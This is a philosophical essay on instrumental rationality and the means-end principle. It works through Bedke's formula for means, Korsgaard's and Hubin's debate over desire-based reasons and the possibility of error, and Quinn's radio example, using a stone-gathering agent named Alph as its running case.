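In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example, Professor Procrastinate has been asked to review a book, and he ought to review it. Accepting the invitation is a necessary means to reviewing the book, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that he very probably would write it. Procrastinate seems to have less reason to accept than Dispatch has, and perhaps he ought not to accept. If so, both Strong Reasons Necessity and Ought Necessity are false.

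Benjamin Kiesewetter defends Ought Necessity. If Procrastinate ought to accept the invitation and write the review, and also ought to decline the invitation, he cannot do everything he ought to do. Kiesewetter thinks that whenever we ought to do each of two things, we can do both. White (2016) replies in *Transmission Failures* that Kiesewetter's defence needs this principle, and another about how reasons transmit, in unqualified forms that we should not accept.

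Alph has no rival desire that could distract him, so in this example the uncertainty comes from a ferry. He could gather stones for twelve hours in a quarry across the river, or for eight hours in a field nearby. To reach the quarry, he has to spend the morning waiting for a ferry that comes only one day in ten. If it doesn't come, it will be too late to gather anywhere else. Strong Reasons Necessity implies that his reason to wait is as strong as his reason to spend twelve hours in the quarry, which is stronger than his reason to go to the field. But he should obviously go to the field, because waiting would give him only 1.2 hours of gathering on average.

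The ferry case is not a counterexample to Ought Necessity. Procrastinate could write the review if he chose to, but Alph cannot make the ferry come, so we need not say that Alph ought to gather stones in the quarry.

Some means contribute to an end without affecting whether it comes about. Suppose a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. If she also gives a second drug, it will neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third drug, which will relieve the pain instead. However little trouble it is to give the second drug, she ought not to bother. This suggests that she has no reason to give it, rather than a reason that the trouble outweighs.

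Suppose the gate to the east field will open by itself at dawn. Alph could pull a rope that stops it from opening by itself and instead opens it at exactly the same moment. If pulling the rope takes even a second from his gathering, he ought to leave it alone. If it takes nothing from his gathering, we can't point to a small drawback to show that he has no reason to pull it, because lost gathering is the only drawback for him. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Niko Kolodny's "Instrumental Reasons" (2018) deals with such cases by requiring that a means be "nonsuperfluous" as well as making the end more probable.

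### Bedke's account

Matthew Bedke, writing in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2017), tries to explain both what a means is and how strong a reason we have to take it. We begin with all the actions available to the agent, described so that she must do exactly one of them. We then find the worst of these for a given end, which is the one that makes the end least likely. Any other action is a means to the end if it makes the end more likely than the worst action would. The strength of the reason to take it is:

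*weight of the end × (chance of the end given this action − chance of the end given the worst action)*

Staying put is Alph's worst option, because it gives him no chance of gathering stones. If his desire to gather them has a weight of 10, going east therefore scores 10 × (0.8 − 0) = 8 and going west scores 10 × (0.5 − 0) = 5, the same as before.

Bedke defends comparing every option with the worst one by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Suppose he has a 0.75 chance of finishing a paper if he stays at home, 0.5 if he goes to the park and 0.25 if he goes to the cinema. If we compared each option with the average of the others, going to the park would not be a means to finishing the paper, because the average of 0.75 and 0.25 is also 0.5. But if his chance at home fell to 0.74, going to the park would become a means. It is hard to see why a slightly lower chance at home should have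 this effect. And if we counted every action that leaves some chance of finishing the paper as a means, going to the cinema would count, even though it is the option least likely to lead to a finished paper.

One drawback of Bedke's proposal is that whether an action is a means depends on what else the agent can do. If Alph has to go to one field or the other, going west is the worst option, so it has a weight of 0 and is not a means to gathering stones. Going east has a weight of 3. Bedke admits to being "conflicted" about this. But it doesn't affect what Alph should do, because going east is still better by 3.

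The formula gives a plausible result for Procrastinate. Suppose reviewing the book has a weight of 10. If there is a 0.1 chance that Procrastinate will write the review if he accepts, his reason to accept has a strength of only 1, while Dispatch, whose chance is 0.9, has a reason with a strength of 9. The formula also doesn't give Alph a reason to scratch his ear, because it measures every action directly against the end.

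If the doctor can only give the second drug or withhold it, the patient's pain will go away in both cases, so neither option is better than the worst one and neither gets any weight. If she could also cancel the treatment, giving the drug and withholding it would get the same weight. Bedke suggests elsewhere in the paper that this kind of tie is harmless. If an end gives us as much reason to do nothing as to press a button, even the slightest drawback to pressing it will tip the balance towards doing nothing. The same applies to Alph's rope.

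Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, proposes a different measure. He divides the proportion of people who used the means among those who achieved the end by the proportion who used it among those who did not. The reason for the end transmits to the means only if this ratio is greater than one. In his example, 0.1 per cent of rich people got rich by winning the lottery, while 30 per cent of people who are not rich have bought a ticket. The ratio is about 0.003, so wanting to be rich gives you no reason to buy a ticket.

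But this result seems to come from the figures, not the measure. The ratio is greater than one exactly when people who use the means are more likely to achieve the end than people who do not. The figure of 0.1 per cent leaves out rich people who bought losing tickets, and Stegenga himself says we should compare people who are alike in the other ways that affect their chances. If someone wants only to be rich and has no better use for the price of a ticket, she seems to have a reason to buy one.

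Under Bedke's formula, Alph has a reason to kill the farmer, because killing him makes gathering stones more likely than walking away does. Bedke does allow for "anti-ends", things we have an ultimate reason not to bring about, and these can count against a means. A value-based theorist can say that the farmer's death is an anti-end for Alph, but a desire-based theorist can say this only if Alph wants something besides gathering stones.

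### A second desire

Suppose that Alph now also wants, for its own sake, to stay dry. He is no longer single-minded. The route to the east field crosses a river, so he is certain to get wet if he goes that way, but he will stay dry if he goes west or stays put. We can find the strength of his reasons from each desire and add them together, keeping the weight on stones at 10:

| Weight on staying dry | Go east | Go west | Stay put |
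|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| 4 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

Alph ought to go east if staying dry has a weight of 2 and west if it has a weight of 4. The two routes tie at a weight of 3. When Alph had only one desire, its strength made no difference to which field he should choose. With two desires, the strength of each matters relative to the other. Doubling both weights would double every total and leave the best route unchanged.

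A second desire also lets us say that one reason outweighs another. If Alph cared about the farmer's life, a desire-based theorist could say that Alph's reason to spare the farmer outweighs his reason to kill him, but only if Alph cared enough.

### Do the two desires tell Alph to add?

These totals determine what Alph ought to do only if he ought to follow the greater total. His desire to gather stones favours going east, and his desire to stay dry favours going west or staying put. Neither is a desire to follow the greater total. If we gave him that as a third desire, we would have to decide how much weight it has and how to combine it with the others.

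Alph could follow other rules. He could put stones first and consider staying dry only to break ties, in which case he would go east whichever weight we chose. Or he could refuse to get wet and choose the best dry route, in which case he would always go west. In an appendix, Bedke mentions both kinds of rule, those that rank some sorts of weight above others and those that exclude certain options before comparing the rest, but he does not settle how reasons combine into an "ought".

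He also notes that we may not be able to add up reasons from different ends when the chances of achieving them are linked. Suppose Alph can choose between two other routes, each with a 0.5 chance of stones and a 0.5 chance of staying dry. On one route he will get either both or neither, and on the other he will get exactly one. If stones have a weight of 10 and staying dry has a weight of 2, both routes score 6. But Alph might reasonably care about the risk of getting neither, and his desires for stones and for staying dry don't determine whether he should.

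Desire-based theorists sometimes state the rule for weighing reasons as a separate principle. Dealy (2024), in *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, begins with the principle that we have a reason to do something, in the sense that depends on our beliefs, if we want something and believe that the action is or might be a means to it. He adds that an action is rational if and only if our reasons for it are not weaker than our reasons to do something else. Dealy regards this as part of the role that such reasons play in rationality. If he is right, the rule comes from what it is to be a reason, not from wanting stones and wanting to stay dry.

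One might object that the weights already include the rule. Giving stones a weight of 10 and staying dry a weight of 4 may just mean that Alph prefers the western route and would accept certain other trade-offs. Expected utility theory, the standard mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty, works in roughly this way. But then Alph has, in addition to his two goals, preferences among combinations of stones, dryness and risk, and someone with the same two goals could have different preferences.

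It also matters what we mean by "prefers". If it only means that Alph would choose the western route, he can't make the mistake of choosing against the greater total, because the weights just describe his choices. If the weights measure something else, such as how strongly he feels about stones and about staying dry, he could choose against the greater total, but we still need a reason for him to follow it.

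## Can an agent with one desire fail to do what it ought?

If the weights on Alph's desires only describe his choices, he can never choose against them. The same difficulty arises when he has a single desire. Suppose Alph knows there are stones in the east field and spends the morning sitting on a log. It seems he ought to have been gathering stones. But if what an agent wants is whatever it pursues, then Alph wanted to sit on a log this morning, and he did what he wanted.

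Christine Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, uses this difficulty against the Humean tradition, which she thinks cannot explain how the means-end principle guides anyone. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A principle is a norm for an agent only if it can guide her.
2. It cannot guide her if she cannot violate it.
3. On the Humean account, an agent's end is whatever she wants most, and what she actually does settles what she wants most.
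4. So anything she does counts as following the means-end principle, and she cannot violate it.
5. So the principle is not a norm for her.

The main reply is Donald Hubin's *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001), which defends a desire-based theory. He doubts that Hume equated people's ends with their conduct, because Hume says in the *Treatise* that we sometimes choose means that are insufficient for our ends. But Hubin agrees with Korsgaard that a theory of reasons would be useless if nobody could fall short of it.

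### The king whom nobody disobeys

Hubin illustrates the fault with the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who cares above all about obedience. When the little prince yawns, the king forbids him to yawn. The prince says he can't help it, so the king orders him to yawn. The prince is now too frightened to yawn, so the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king looks in an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight.

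This king's commands carry no authority because he works out what will happen anyway and then orders it. The lack of disobedience isn't the reason, since a ruler with very willing subjects might never be disobeyed either, and her commands would still be commands.

A desire-based theory has the same fault if we combine it with what Hubin calls the doctrine of revealed preference, on which to prefer A to B just is to choose A over B, or to be disposed to. This doctrine goes beyond the claim that people's choices are good evidence of what they prefer, which could be all that economists mean when they sometimes say that choice reveals preference. Hubin quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that if we define preference in terms of choice, "you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency".

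Hubin thinks that even inconsistency is impossible. The usual example of an inconsistent agent is a woman who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can charge her a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, leaving her with what she started with and three dollars less. Arnold visits a spa where it costs a dollar to enter each room. He sits in the Jacuzzi, moves to the sauna, swims in the pool and then pays to get back into the Jacuzzi. He too has spent three dollars to return to where he started, but this isn't irrational, because he wanted some time in each room.

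If we go only by behaviour, the woman is just like Arnold. Perhaps she wanted to own each thing for a little while. We call her irrational because we assume we know something about her preferences apart from her choices, but people who define preferences as choices aren't entitled to assume that.

So Hubin blames the definition of preference and keeps the desire-based theory. He also argues that the definition is useless for predicting what people will do. A choice shows what someone prefers only in the exact situation she was in, since we can't learn from her behaviour alone which features of the situation mattered to her. If we watch Alph carry stones to the pile, for example, we still don't know whether he would accept the bulldozer.

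Fyfe does not define desires as choices either. In *Korsgaard on Instrumental Rationality* (2018), he says that Korsgaard is arguing against a theory nearly 300 years old and that he wants to offer a more modern one. He treats a desire as a force, and forces do not always move things, so Alph could want to gather stones throughout the morning he spends on the log.

Korsgaard expects her opponents to distinguish what a person really wants from what he does. She replies that they then need a further principle, that he ought to pursue what he really wants. This is part of her argument that the means-end principle cannot stand alone. But it is a separate objection from the claim that no one can fail to follow their desires because, as Hubin points out, if a desire-based theory needs such a principle, it needs it whether or not such failure is possible.

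### Amelia and her mother

Hubin calls a theory "demanding with respect to actions" if it can require something that the agent does not do. A desire-based theory can be demanding in this way. Hubin's example is Amelia, who says things that start a quarrel whenever she talks to her overbearing mother. She says them voluntarily, but she isn't trying to start quarrels and would much rather avoid them. A desire-based theorist can therefore tell her that she has a reason not to say them.

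Now suppose that Amelia does start holding her tongue. She wants a healthy relationship with her mother more than anything else, and she thinks her mother will become less overbearing if they stop quarrelling. In fact, her mother will change only if Amelia stands up to her. Amelia is succeeding in her pursuit, but the theory implies that she ought to have a different one. So an agent can also fail to do what she ought by pursuing the wrong thing. Hubin adds that if Amelia had no way of knowing about her mistake, it doesn't count against her rationality. It would still be good advice to stand up to her mother.

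Hubin argues that even ultimate ends can be criticised. Suppose that Amelia could have a healthy relationship with her mother only by giving up everything else she wants, which she won't do. As long as she wants the relationship for its own sake, she keeps putting time into it and gets less of the other things. She would do better to stop wanting it, if she can. Hubin calls a theory that allows this criticism "instrumentally demanding" with respect to ends. An "intrinsically demanding" theory would allow that something could be wrong with the end itself, which no desire-based theory can do.

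Hubin thinks it begs the question to insist that a theory of reasons must be intrinsically demanding, since desire-based theorists deny that ultimate ends are open to such criticism. He is right that insisting on it is not an argument. But someone might have independent grounds for thinking that the madman ought not to want a nuclear war, and could reasonably object to a theory that gives no basis for criticizing that desire.

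### How Alph can go wrong

It is hard to construct a case for Alph that parallels Amelia's quarrels with her mother. Many people in Amelia's position snap at their mothers because, at some level, they want the last word. Hubin says that an unconscious motive explains some of these cases but not all. Alph's would have to be a case it doesn't explain, because his only motive for doing anything intentionally is to gather stones. Perhaps he throws stones onto the pile so noisily that the farmer comes and chases him away. He is not trying to attract the farmer. But if he knows that the noise brings the farmer and that he could put the stones down quietly, it is puzzling that he keeps throwing them, and we cannot explain it by saying that he enjoys the noise.

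We usually blame temptation when people know what would serve their ends and don't do it. Alph has no other desire to tempt him, so his failures must have another cause.

The easiest failure to find is one caused by false belief. Alph might spend a week clearing thorn bushes because he falsely believes there are stones under them. Given the facts, he ought to have spent the week somewhere else. This mistake requires only one desire, so a desire-based theory can criticise Alph's pursuits as well as Amelia's. But as Broome notes, someone who fails to take the means to her end because of her beliefs can still be entirely rational.

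Alph can also go wrong when his beliefs are true. He knows that the east field is better, but he is counting his steps and turns west at the fork. He may even be able to make this kind of mistake while paying attention. In *The Error Condition*, Fix borrows an example from J. L. Austin, who imagines hearing the order "Right turn" and turning left, although nothing distracted him and he knows his right from his left. Austin calls this "a simple, pure mistake", and having only one desire would not prevent Alph from making it.

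According to Fix, Korsgaard's examples of failing to take the means include people who are made inert by depression, paralysed by terror, or unable to face the means because they are painful. Alph can't shrink from pain unless he wants to avoid it, which would be a second desire, and the same is probably true of terror. Depression is more complicated. It might remove his desire to gather stones, in which case he no longer has an end and, on a desire-based theory, there is nothing he ought to do. Or it might leave the desire in place but stop it from moving him, in which case he fails to do what he ought.

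Alph sits on the log all day in both cases, so we need other evidence to tell them apart. If desires are pleasant or unpleasant thoughts, as Fehige holds, we could ask whether the idea of gathering stones still pleases him. This won't work for Alph as Fyfe describes him, since he may feel nothing. We could wait to see whether he goes back to the field when the depression lifts, but the desire might have gone away and come back. There may still be a fact about whether he lost the desire, even if we have trouble discovering it.

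Whether a malfunction is a lapse of rationality depends on where it occurs. If the gate jams, Alph doesn't reach the field, but Broome argues in *Practical reason* that an obstruction outside the mind need not involve any such lapse. A person's rationality depends only on her mind, and Alph's mind could have been the same if the gate had opened. Suppose instead that he intends to gather stones and believes he must open the gate to do so, but never forms the intention to open it. Broome counts that as a lapse of rationality, even if Alph is able to form the intention.

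One might object that some of these are not failures to do what Alph ought. If "ought" implies "can", and Alph has broken his leg, then it is not true that he ought to walk to the field. The same may hold if depression really makes it impossible for him to go. But the objection doesn't apply to the wrong turning, because Alph was able to go east in the same sense that someone who trips on the stairs was able to climb them. He can tell east from west, and he has turned the right way hundreds of times.

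### The singing man

John Broome describes a more extreme case than any of these, a man who intends to live but sits singing on the windowsill of his burning hotel. Unlike Alph at the fork, he has plenty of time to notice his mistake. He can jump, and nothing in the story gives him a motive to stay. We can even suppose that he wants only to live.

Suppose a man whose one goal is to live keeps singing instead of stepping out of the way of a cart. Anyone who identifies a person's ends with his conduct will say that he must have wanted to sing. But people who reject that view may also doubt that he intends to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that having an intention or desire partly consists in having some tendency to take suitable means. If so, we could not make sense of a man who intended to live but had never stepped out of the way of a cart.

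But a tendency need not show itself on every occasion. Suppose this man has always taken good care of himself until tonight. Then it is more plausible that something has gone badly wrong with him than that he stopped wanting to live just when the fire broke out. So it seems that an agent with one desire can fail to do what it ought, even when it knows what that is, provided it does not always fail.

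### When wanting something gets in the way of it

Hubin's instrumental criticism of ultimate ends depends on Amelia having several. Her hopeless desire is a bad one for her to have because it uses up time she could spend on other things she wants. Suppose Alph's desire is equally hopeless because there are no stones left anywhere. He wears himself out looking for them, but this doesn't keep him from getting anything he wants. His desire gives him no reason either to keep it or to get rid of it.

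Some of the criticism still applies if trying to achieve an end prevents the agent from achieving it. Suppose a woman wants only to be asleep and lies awake because she is trying so hard. She might drop off if she read a dull book, even while still wanting to, in which case the fault is in how she pursues her end and not in the end itself. But if wanting to be asleep keeps her awake whatever she does, her desire gives her a reason to get rid of that desire.

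Alph could not solve such a problem by simply losing his desire, because he would not gather stones without some motive, whereas people can fall asleep without wanting to. Suppose that a landowner hires people to gather stones all year round but turns away anyone who wants to do it for its own sake, and that there are hardly any stones elsewhere. Alph now has a reason to take a pill that replaces his desire with a desire to obey the landowner. Unlike the pill that would make him want to sit in a field, this one would let him spend more of his time gathering stones.

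So on a desire-based theory, a single-minded agent sometimes ought not to have its one ultimate end. But this is only because wanting to gather stones is a poor way of getting to gather them. The theory gives no grounds for claiming that Alph would be better employed doing something else.

### Kant's puzzle

Kant's claim that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means raises a similar difficulty. He called this connection analytic, which means roughly that it follows from what willing an end is, as being unmarried follows from being a bachelor. But if willing an end includes willing the means, nobody can will the end without willing the means, and so nobody could disobey an imperative to will them. On this reading, the singing man never willed to live, and if Alph refuses to open the gate, he never willed to gather stones.

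Kant avoids this result by adding that the claim holds so far as reason has decisive influence on the agent's actions. The singing man can now will to live and still stay on the windowsill, because reason does not have decisive influence on him. But then the analytic claim concerns only people whom reason controls, and it doesn't explain why anyone else ought to be like them. It is also analytic that a perfectly punctual person arrives on time, but this gives someone who is running late no reason to hurry. A Kantian may say that we can choose whether to care about punctuality but not whether to be rational, but she needs an argument for that, and the meaning of "will" does not provide one.

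In the *Groundwork*, Kant also says that "ought" is out of place for a perfectly rational will, since such a will already does what reason recommends. Human beings need imperatives because their inclinations can pull them against reason. Alph has no inclination that pulls against his end, but he can still take a wrong turning, so he is not perfectly rational.

### What if Alph never went wrong?

Suppose we remove this possibility too, so that Alph always has true beliefs about the fields and never slips, freezes or daydreams. If a norm must be something the agent can violate, the means-end principle is not a norm for him. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay likewise uses the possibility of violation as one of two tests for an instrumental norm, and argues that no version of the norm passes both.

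Hubin gives two cases in which a norm seems to guide someone who cannot violate it. In the first, he imagines himself as a subject in Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which experimenters ordered people to give another person electric shocks that were in fact fake. He refuses to press the button because he thinks one should not harm the innocent. Pressing it would harm nobody, so he cannot violate that norm, but it still guides him. In the second, he thinks he has spotted a fallacy in a visiting speaker's proof and keeps quiet because it would be rude to point it out. The proof is valid, so it is logically impossible for him to expose a fallacy in it.

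These cases show that a norm can guide someone who cannot violate it on a particular occasion. But in both, the person believes he could violate it, and on other occasions he could. The cases don't show that a norm could guide an agent who was never able to violate it and knew this.

Douglas Lavin's *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004) deals more directly with such an agent. According to Fix, Lavin distinguishes three versions of the requirement that error be possible. On the "logical" version, an agent is subject to a principle only if some kind of action would violate it, whether or not she could perform that action. The "weak imperatival" version adds that she must be able to perform it. The "strong imperatival" version adds that performing it must be a practical error, not just the result of a mistaken belief.

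The three versions disagree about whether the means-end principle could be a norm for Alph, depending on how he can go wrong:

| Version of the requirement | Alph sometimes takes a wrong turning | Alph goes wrong only through false beliefs | Alph cannot go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong imperatival | Yes | No | No |
| Weak imperatival | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logical | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lavin favours the logical version. One of his arguments is that an agent could in principle be perfectly rational, in the sense that her will leads only to correct actions, and not by accident. The imperatival versions seem to imply that the principles she follows do not apply to her. Suppose that Alph gradually cures himself of every tendency to go wrong. On these versions, once he lost the last of them, it would no longer be true that he ought to go to the east field, which is hard to believe because his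 desire and the fields would be the same as before.

Lavin also argues that the imperatival versions do not fit Korsgaard's view of agency. Philosophers like her hold that agents are committed to certain principles because the capacity to act is partly a capacity to follow them. Lavin says that if this capacity were equally a capacity to violate the principles, we could no longer explain why agents are committed only to following them.

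The logical version is still enough to rule out revealed preference. If Alph's end is whatever he does, no kind of action would violate the means-end principle, including actions that he will never perform. If his end is to gather stones, sitting on the log would violate it, even if he could never bring himself to sit there. We can therefore accept Korsgaard's complaint about ends that merely follow conduct without denying that an infallible Alph ought to go east. (The logical version does not explain what is wrong with Saint-Exupéry's king, since a sunset at eight would violate his order for a sunset at twenty to eight. For that we need Hubin's point that the king chose his order to match the almanac.)

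Korsgaard would probably object that nothing guides the infallible Alph. Fix quotes her as saying that we cannot conceive of a perfectly rational will as guided by reason unless we also conceive of it as able to resist reason. If Alph goes east as reliably as apples fall, perhaps the principle only describes what he does. But Fix points out that exceptions disprove descriptions, not norms. If fruit fell at the wrong speed, we would have stated the law of gravity wrongly, but someone who drives on the left along Route 66 does not show that we have misstated American traffic law. Similarly, if Alph did sit down, it would be false that he always takes the means to his end, but it could still be true that he ought to.

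This does not show that Alph has a reason to go east. A clock that loses ten minutes a day is a bad clock, but it has no reason to keep better time. The possibility of error is at most a necessary condition for an authoritative "ought", and a standard-relative "ought" can meet it too.

Fix thinks Lavin's objection about capacities, if it works, counts against all three versions, including the logical one. Each treats deviating from a principle as something an agent does, just as complying is something she does. If the capacity to act were partly a capacity to comply and partly a capacity to deviate, its principle would require her to do both, which is impossible. If she had a separate capacity for each, she would need to know which to use, and she could ask whether to comply with any answer or deviate from it.

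Fix solves this by treating error as something that can happen when an agent exercises a capacity. Someone who can walk can also trip, but tripping is not another skill she has learned. Fix quotes Gilbert Ryle, who called the ability to spell a competence and the possibility of misspelling a liability. This account suits Alph well because he has no desire that could turn him against his own end. When he goes wrong, it is always because of a failure in his gathering or in his efforts to reach the stones.

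Fix also claims that even a perfectly rational human being can make this kind of error. His example is an expert who is building an enormous sandcastle when an undersea volcano sends a wave that destroys it. The expert fails to finish the castle, but it is less clear that he fails to do what he ought. Suppose an infallible Alph goes to the east field and it floods without warning. If the other fields flooded too, he could have done nothing better. If the west field stayed dry, then given the facts he ought to have gone there. But he went wrong only because he could not have known about the flood, and it seems odd to call that a practical error.

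## Must there be a reason for the goal before there is a reason for the means?

Even if Alph can fail to take the means to what he desires, he may still have had no reason to take them. Many critics of desire-based theories think he had none. They accept that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means, but deny that serving an end can produce a reason where there was none before.

Borrowed money works in a similar way. Suppose a neighbour lends Alph ten pounds that she borrowed from her sister, who borrowed it from a friend. However many lenders there are, somebody must have had ten pounds without borrowing it. The critics think that Alph's reason to fetch the wheelbarrow likewise has to come from a reason to gather stones:

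1. Alph has a reason to fetch the wheelbarrow only if fetching it serves an end that he has a reason to pursue.
2. The only end it serves is gathering stones.
3. Alph has no reason to gather stones. He doesn't gather them for the sake of anything else, and nothing recommends gathering them for its own sake.
4. So Alph has no reason to fetch the wheelbarrow.

Gathering stones does not supply its own reason merely by making more gathering possible. Suppose that gathering today keeps Alph strong enough to gather tomorrow. Today's gathering is then a means to tomorrow's, but that gives him a reason to gather today only if he has a reason to gather tomorrow. If he lives forever, he can always point to the next day, but this doesn't explain where the reason comes from, just as an endless line of borrowers wouldn't explain where the money came from.

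### Korsgaard's two versions of the principle

Korsgaard concludes that the means-end principle cannot stand alone. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's account of hypothetical imperatives, includes two of her formulations of the principle. On the first, you have a reason to take the means to an end if you *have a reason* to pursue that end. On the second, it is enough that you *are going* to pursue it.

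On one version of the means-end principle, Alph has a reason to fetch the wheelbarrow simply because he is going to gather stones. But this version derives a reason from a mere fact about what he is going to do. On another version, he must also have a reason to gather stones. This avoids the problem, but the principle then doesn't apply to him until something else gives him that reason. So Korsgaard argues that someone who accepts the means-end principle as the only principle of practical reason cannot also hold that desiring something is a reason to pursue it.

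Hubin at first replies that the further principle Korsgaard asks for, that people ought to pursue what they really want, only repeats the desire-based theory. But he then separates two claims that such a theory combines. The first, which he thinks nobody disputes, is that a reason to pursue an end gives a reason to take the means to it. The second is that reasons depend ultimately on the agent's desires, values or similar attitudes. This second claim is not about means, so Korsgaard is right that a desire-based theorist accepts more than the means-end principle. That counts against anyone who says that the principle is all there is to practical reason.

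She also makes a stronger claim. In the abstract of a later reprint, Korsgaard says that we are not required to take the means to our ends unless there are also ends we are required to have. The argument about borrowed reasons doesn't show this. In one of Raz's examples, a person could spend her free time reading either Conrad's *Lord Jim* or Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. She has a reason to read each, but she would do nothing wrong by leaving either unread. If she settles on Conrad, she surely has a reason to borrow *Lord Jim* from the library. So even if an end has to have a reason behind it, it need not be compulsory. (Korsgaard has further grounds for her claim, which concern what it is to will an end.)

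### Hubin's three claims

Hubin calls the difficulty the grounding problem, and he presents it as three claims that a desire-based theorist may find herself making:

- Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
- Ends cannot convey reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Ultimate ends are not open to rational evaluation in themselves.

If all three are true, practical reason never supports any goal or action. Alph could have a reason to fetch the wheelbarrow only if he had a reason to gather stones. Gathering stones serves no further end of his, and we cannot say that it is rational in itself. So he has no more reason to fetch the wheelbarrow than to sit on his log or walk off the cliff. This is the scepticism Millgram finds in Hume, but here it follows from claims people make in defence of means-end reasoning.

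The same three claims also rule out reasons to take the means when an agent has more ends. A woman might exercise to stay healthy and stay healthy so that she can climb mountains, but if she does the climbing for its own sake, the claims imply that she has no reason to exercise.

We can avoid this result by rejecting any one of the three claims. Raz and Korsgaard think there can be reasons for and against ultimate ends. Hubin thinks an end can give us reasons to take the means to it even if there is no reason for the end itself. It may be more natural to say that Alph has a reason to gather stones simply because he wants to. This means giving up the claim that practical reason endorses things only as means, since gathering stones isn't a means to anything. We would also have to explain how wanting to do something could be a reason to do it.

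### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn (1993) doubted that wanting something gives a person a reason to pursue it, at least on the popular view that wanting is just a disposition to act. In *Putting rationality in its place*, he imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not turn the radios on to hear music, news or anything else. The state consists only of the disposition. Quinn cannot see how it gives him "even a prima facie reason" to turn on a radio, even when doing so would be no trouble. The state might help explain why he turned one on, but it would not make turning it on sensible.

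Hubin agrees that a mere disposition gives no reason, but he denies that a mere disposition is a desire. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, to become tongue-tied when they meet celebrities and to get angry with their former spouses, but it does not follow that they value any of this. He adds that Quinn, just before introducing the radio example, acknowledges that his opponents consider a disposition to act only one element of a desire.

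Hubin's examples are not much like Quinn's, though. A man who nods off in meetings doesn't look for meetings to nod off in, whereas Quinn's radio man acts intentionally, as Smithies and Weiss describe him in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. He will go into a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired with explosives. On the common view that desires combine with beliefs to produce action, he does desire to turn on radios.

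Fyfe's account of desire seems to have the same implication. If a desire is a force that moves an agent to make a proposition true, the radio man has one, and Alph differs from him only in the proposition he is moved to make true. Neither needs to feel anything. So if the radio man has no reason to turn on a radio, it is hard to see why Alph has a reason to gather stones. We may find Alph easier to sympathise with, but perhaps only because people in our world gather stones for purposes he doesn't have, such as clearing fields and building walls.

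### What could we add to the disposition?

If Alph enjoys gathering stones, he seems to have a reason to gather them, but a value-based theorist will say this is because pleasure is worth having. Pleasure may also be the wrong reason, because if only pleasure mattered, Alph would have as much reason to take a pill that gave him the same pleasure while he sat in the field. Fyfe's Alph would refuse the pill because it would keep him from the stones.

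Appealing to regret has a similar problem. If Alph feels awful after a day without stones, he has a reason to avoid feeling awful, but he could do that by taking a pill that stopped the regret. His regret might instead be a sign that he missed something worth doing, but it doesn't settle whether gathering stones is worth doing, because people can regret missing things that were not worth having.

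Smithies and Weiss think the radio man lacks a feeling of attraction to turning on radios. They imagine him asking himself why he keeps doing it. He doesn't feel like listening to the radio, he doesn't enjoy turning radios on, and it benefits nobody. He can't even tell by reflection that he has the disposition, and has to infer it from his behaviour. He can reasonably conclude only that he has no reason to do it. They also argue that someone has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has one. If the radio man felt attracted to turning on radios for its own sake, he could notice the feeling and conclude that he had a reason.

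Their argument concerns what it is rational for someone to do given the information she has, so in their sense the woman who thinks the petrol is gin has a reason to drink it. They also accept that someone with a yen to drink a can of paint, an example from Donald Davidson, has a reason to drink it. Normally his much stronger reason not to make himself ill outweighs it, but they allow that it might be rational for him to act on the yen if he had no reason to expect illness or no reason to care. By that standard, a single-minded Alph who felt attracted to gathering stones would have a reason to gather them.

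Smithies and Weiss argue that a feeling of attraction provides a reason even if a disposition doesn't, because attraction presents its object in a positive light, while a mere compulsion, such as an irresistible urge to vomit, does not. They say that someone who feels attracted to an action therefore has a reason to believe it has some value, and that this gives her a reason to do it even if it has none. This answer is reasonable as long as Alph doesn't know whether gathering stones has any value. If he knows that it has none, he might still feel attracted to it, but we can no longer explain his reason by saying that he has grounds for thinking it valuable.

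Quinn proposes that the man needs to think that what he is moved to do leads to something good or away from something bad. This would make his behaviour easier to understand, because we would know what he saw in turning on radios. But such a thought can be false, as the drinker's belief about the bottle was. To know whether the facts give Alph a reason to gather stones, we need to know whether gathering them is good, not only whether he thinks it is.

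Hubin bases an agent's reasons on what she intrinsically values, and he treats valuing something as an attitude that people happen to have, not as a discovery about what is worth having. He sees that we could give a person a disposition to bring something about, pleasant feelings towards it and regret at missed chances, and still wonder whether all this gives him a reason. Hubin suspects that this was Quinn's real worry. Adding more attitudes makes Alph seem less like a malfunctioning machine, but each is another fact about his psychology, and a critic who doubts that the original fact gives him a reason can doubt that the new ones do.

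### The rule that is neither valid nor invalid

Hubin therefore tries to show that an ultimate end does not need a reason behind it. He draws on a dispute among legal positivists, who hold that law is only a product of human activity. Their opponents, natural-law theorists, think that a law is valid only if it conforms in some way to a natural law that exists independently of human activity.

For a positivist, a law gets its validity from a more basic law. A council's parking rule, for example, might be valid because the council made it under powers given by a statute, and the statute might be valid because the legislature passed it in the way the constitution requires. This chain has to stop at a fundamental law, which raises the question of whether that law is valid.

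Hans Kelsen called the fundamental law the *Grundnorm*, or basic norm, and said that we presuppose its validity. Hubin thinks this is no answer. If the basic norm isn't valid, we need to know how it can make other laws valid. If it is valid, its validity must come from something other than a more basic law. We then need to know why that source doesn't make parking rules valid directly, or make a different and morally better basic norm valid.

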